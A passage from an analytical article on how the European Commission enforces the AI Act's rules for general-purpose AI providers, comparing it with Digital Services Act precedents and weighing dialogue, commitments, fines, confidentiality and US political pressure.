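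**Review by the courts.** As Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* shows, companies can challenge every Commission decision under the Act before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. It reviews orders to withdraw a model only for lawfulness. A company that had to withdraw its model would also need to ask the Court for an urgent suspension, because winning three years later would help it little.

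### Cases by early December 2026

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any Article 93 measure, binding commitment, interim measure, formal proceeding or fine against a GPAI provider under the AI Act. Bloomberg had reported a Commission plan to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission had not yet opened them.

Two cases are easy to mistake for AI Act enforcement but fall under other laws. The order against Meta over WhatsApp rests on competition law. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that in January 2026 the Commission also opened an investigation into X under the DSA over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform.

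### What the Digital Services Act suggests

The Digital Services Act is the closest precedent because the Commission itself enforces its rules for the largest online platforms. Those rules began to apply in August 2023. Christoph writes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It imposed no fines in the first year, but he thinks the early cases persuaded platforms to take the law more seriously.

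The Commission achieved its quickest success by threatening interim measures against TikTok. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and said it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days. The case ended in August, after about three and a half months, when the Commission bound TikTok to its promise to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU.

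The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. This was about two years after it had opened the case and 28 months after the rules began to apply. At the same pace, the first fine for a GPAI provider would come in December 2028, when the model would probably be long out of date.

That fine concerned misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, all of which officials could check fairly directly. The decision did not cover whether X had adequately reduced the risks from illegal content, which is harder to assess. The AI Office may well also start with simpler violations, such as unanswered requests or missing documents, before it tries to prove that a company underestimated the risk of a cyberattack.

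The comparison is imperfect because the DSA allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, twice the limit for GPAI models. Officials can also observe much of what a platform does by using it, whereas the most important evidence about a frontier model is usually held inside the company.

### How hard to enforce

Soares reports that researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders before enforcement began, arguing that the regime's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. Wilson Sonsini notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU's fundamental rights agency have also called for strong enforcement. The Digital SME Alliance, an industry group for smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the break-in at Hugging Face with "silence".

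The Commission has promised "constructive dialogue". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office says its technical compliance dialogues may become more intensive now that it has formal powers. Starting with dialogue makes sense because the rules are new, the Office is small, and a company that answers questions willingly will usually reveal more than one whose lawyers check every sentence. If the Commission rushed its first fine and then lost in court, other providers would be more willing to resist.

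But dialogue without a deadline mostly benefits the provider. Its model stays on sale during the talks, and it may release the next one before they end. Christoph argues that early dialogues need to end in meaningful commitments, because providers will notice if vague assurances are enough. Whether dialogues produce such commitments seems a better test of enforcement than the number of fines. The Commission could give a provider six weeks to offer a commitment that outsiders can check, and start formal action if it doesn't.

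Technology companies worry about fairness, cost and security. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) asks for stronger rights of defence, better protection of the models and more legal certainty. The costs are real, but the largest providers can probably bear them. Wilson Sonsini advises its clients to decide in advance who will handle a request, who will review the answer and how to check its accuracy. A company with many lawyers can do that easily, but a small developer would find it much harder and also faces the €15 million ceiling.

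The fear that secrets will leak is harder to dismiss. A large case would put details of a company's security, test methods and unreleased models into one file. If the Commission used the same evidence against another company, that company's outside experts might see parts of it. The confidentiality rules reduce this risk but can't remove it. The remaining risk is a reason for the Commission to ask precise questions so that it collects less material, but it can do this and still use its powers.

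The US government objects to the fines themselves. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Google's fine was larger than the maximum for the €20 billion provider in the example. Since most companies with the most advanced models are American, enforcement that concentrates on the greatest risks will fall mainly on American firms, even if the Commission treats Mistral the same way.

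A binding commitment takes no money from an American company, so it would be the easiest outcome to defend in Washington. It could also be the best outcome for safety if the terms are strict. The Commission will be tempted to accept weak terms to avoid a trade dispute, and if it doesn't publish them, few people outside the company will be able to tell that they are weak.
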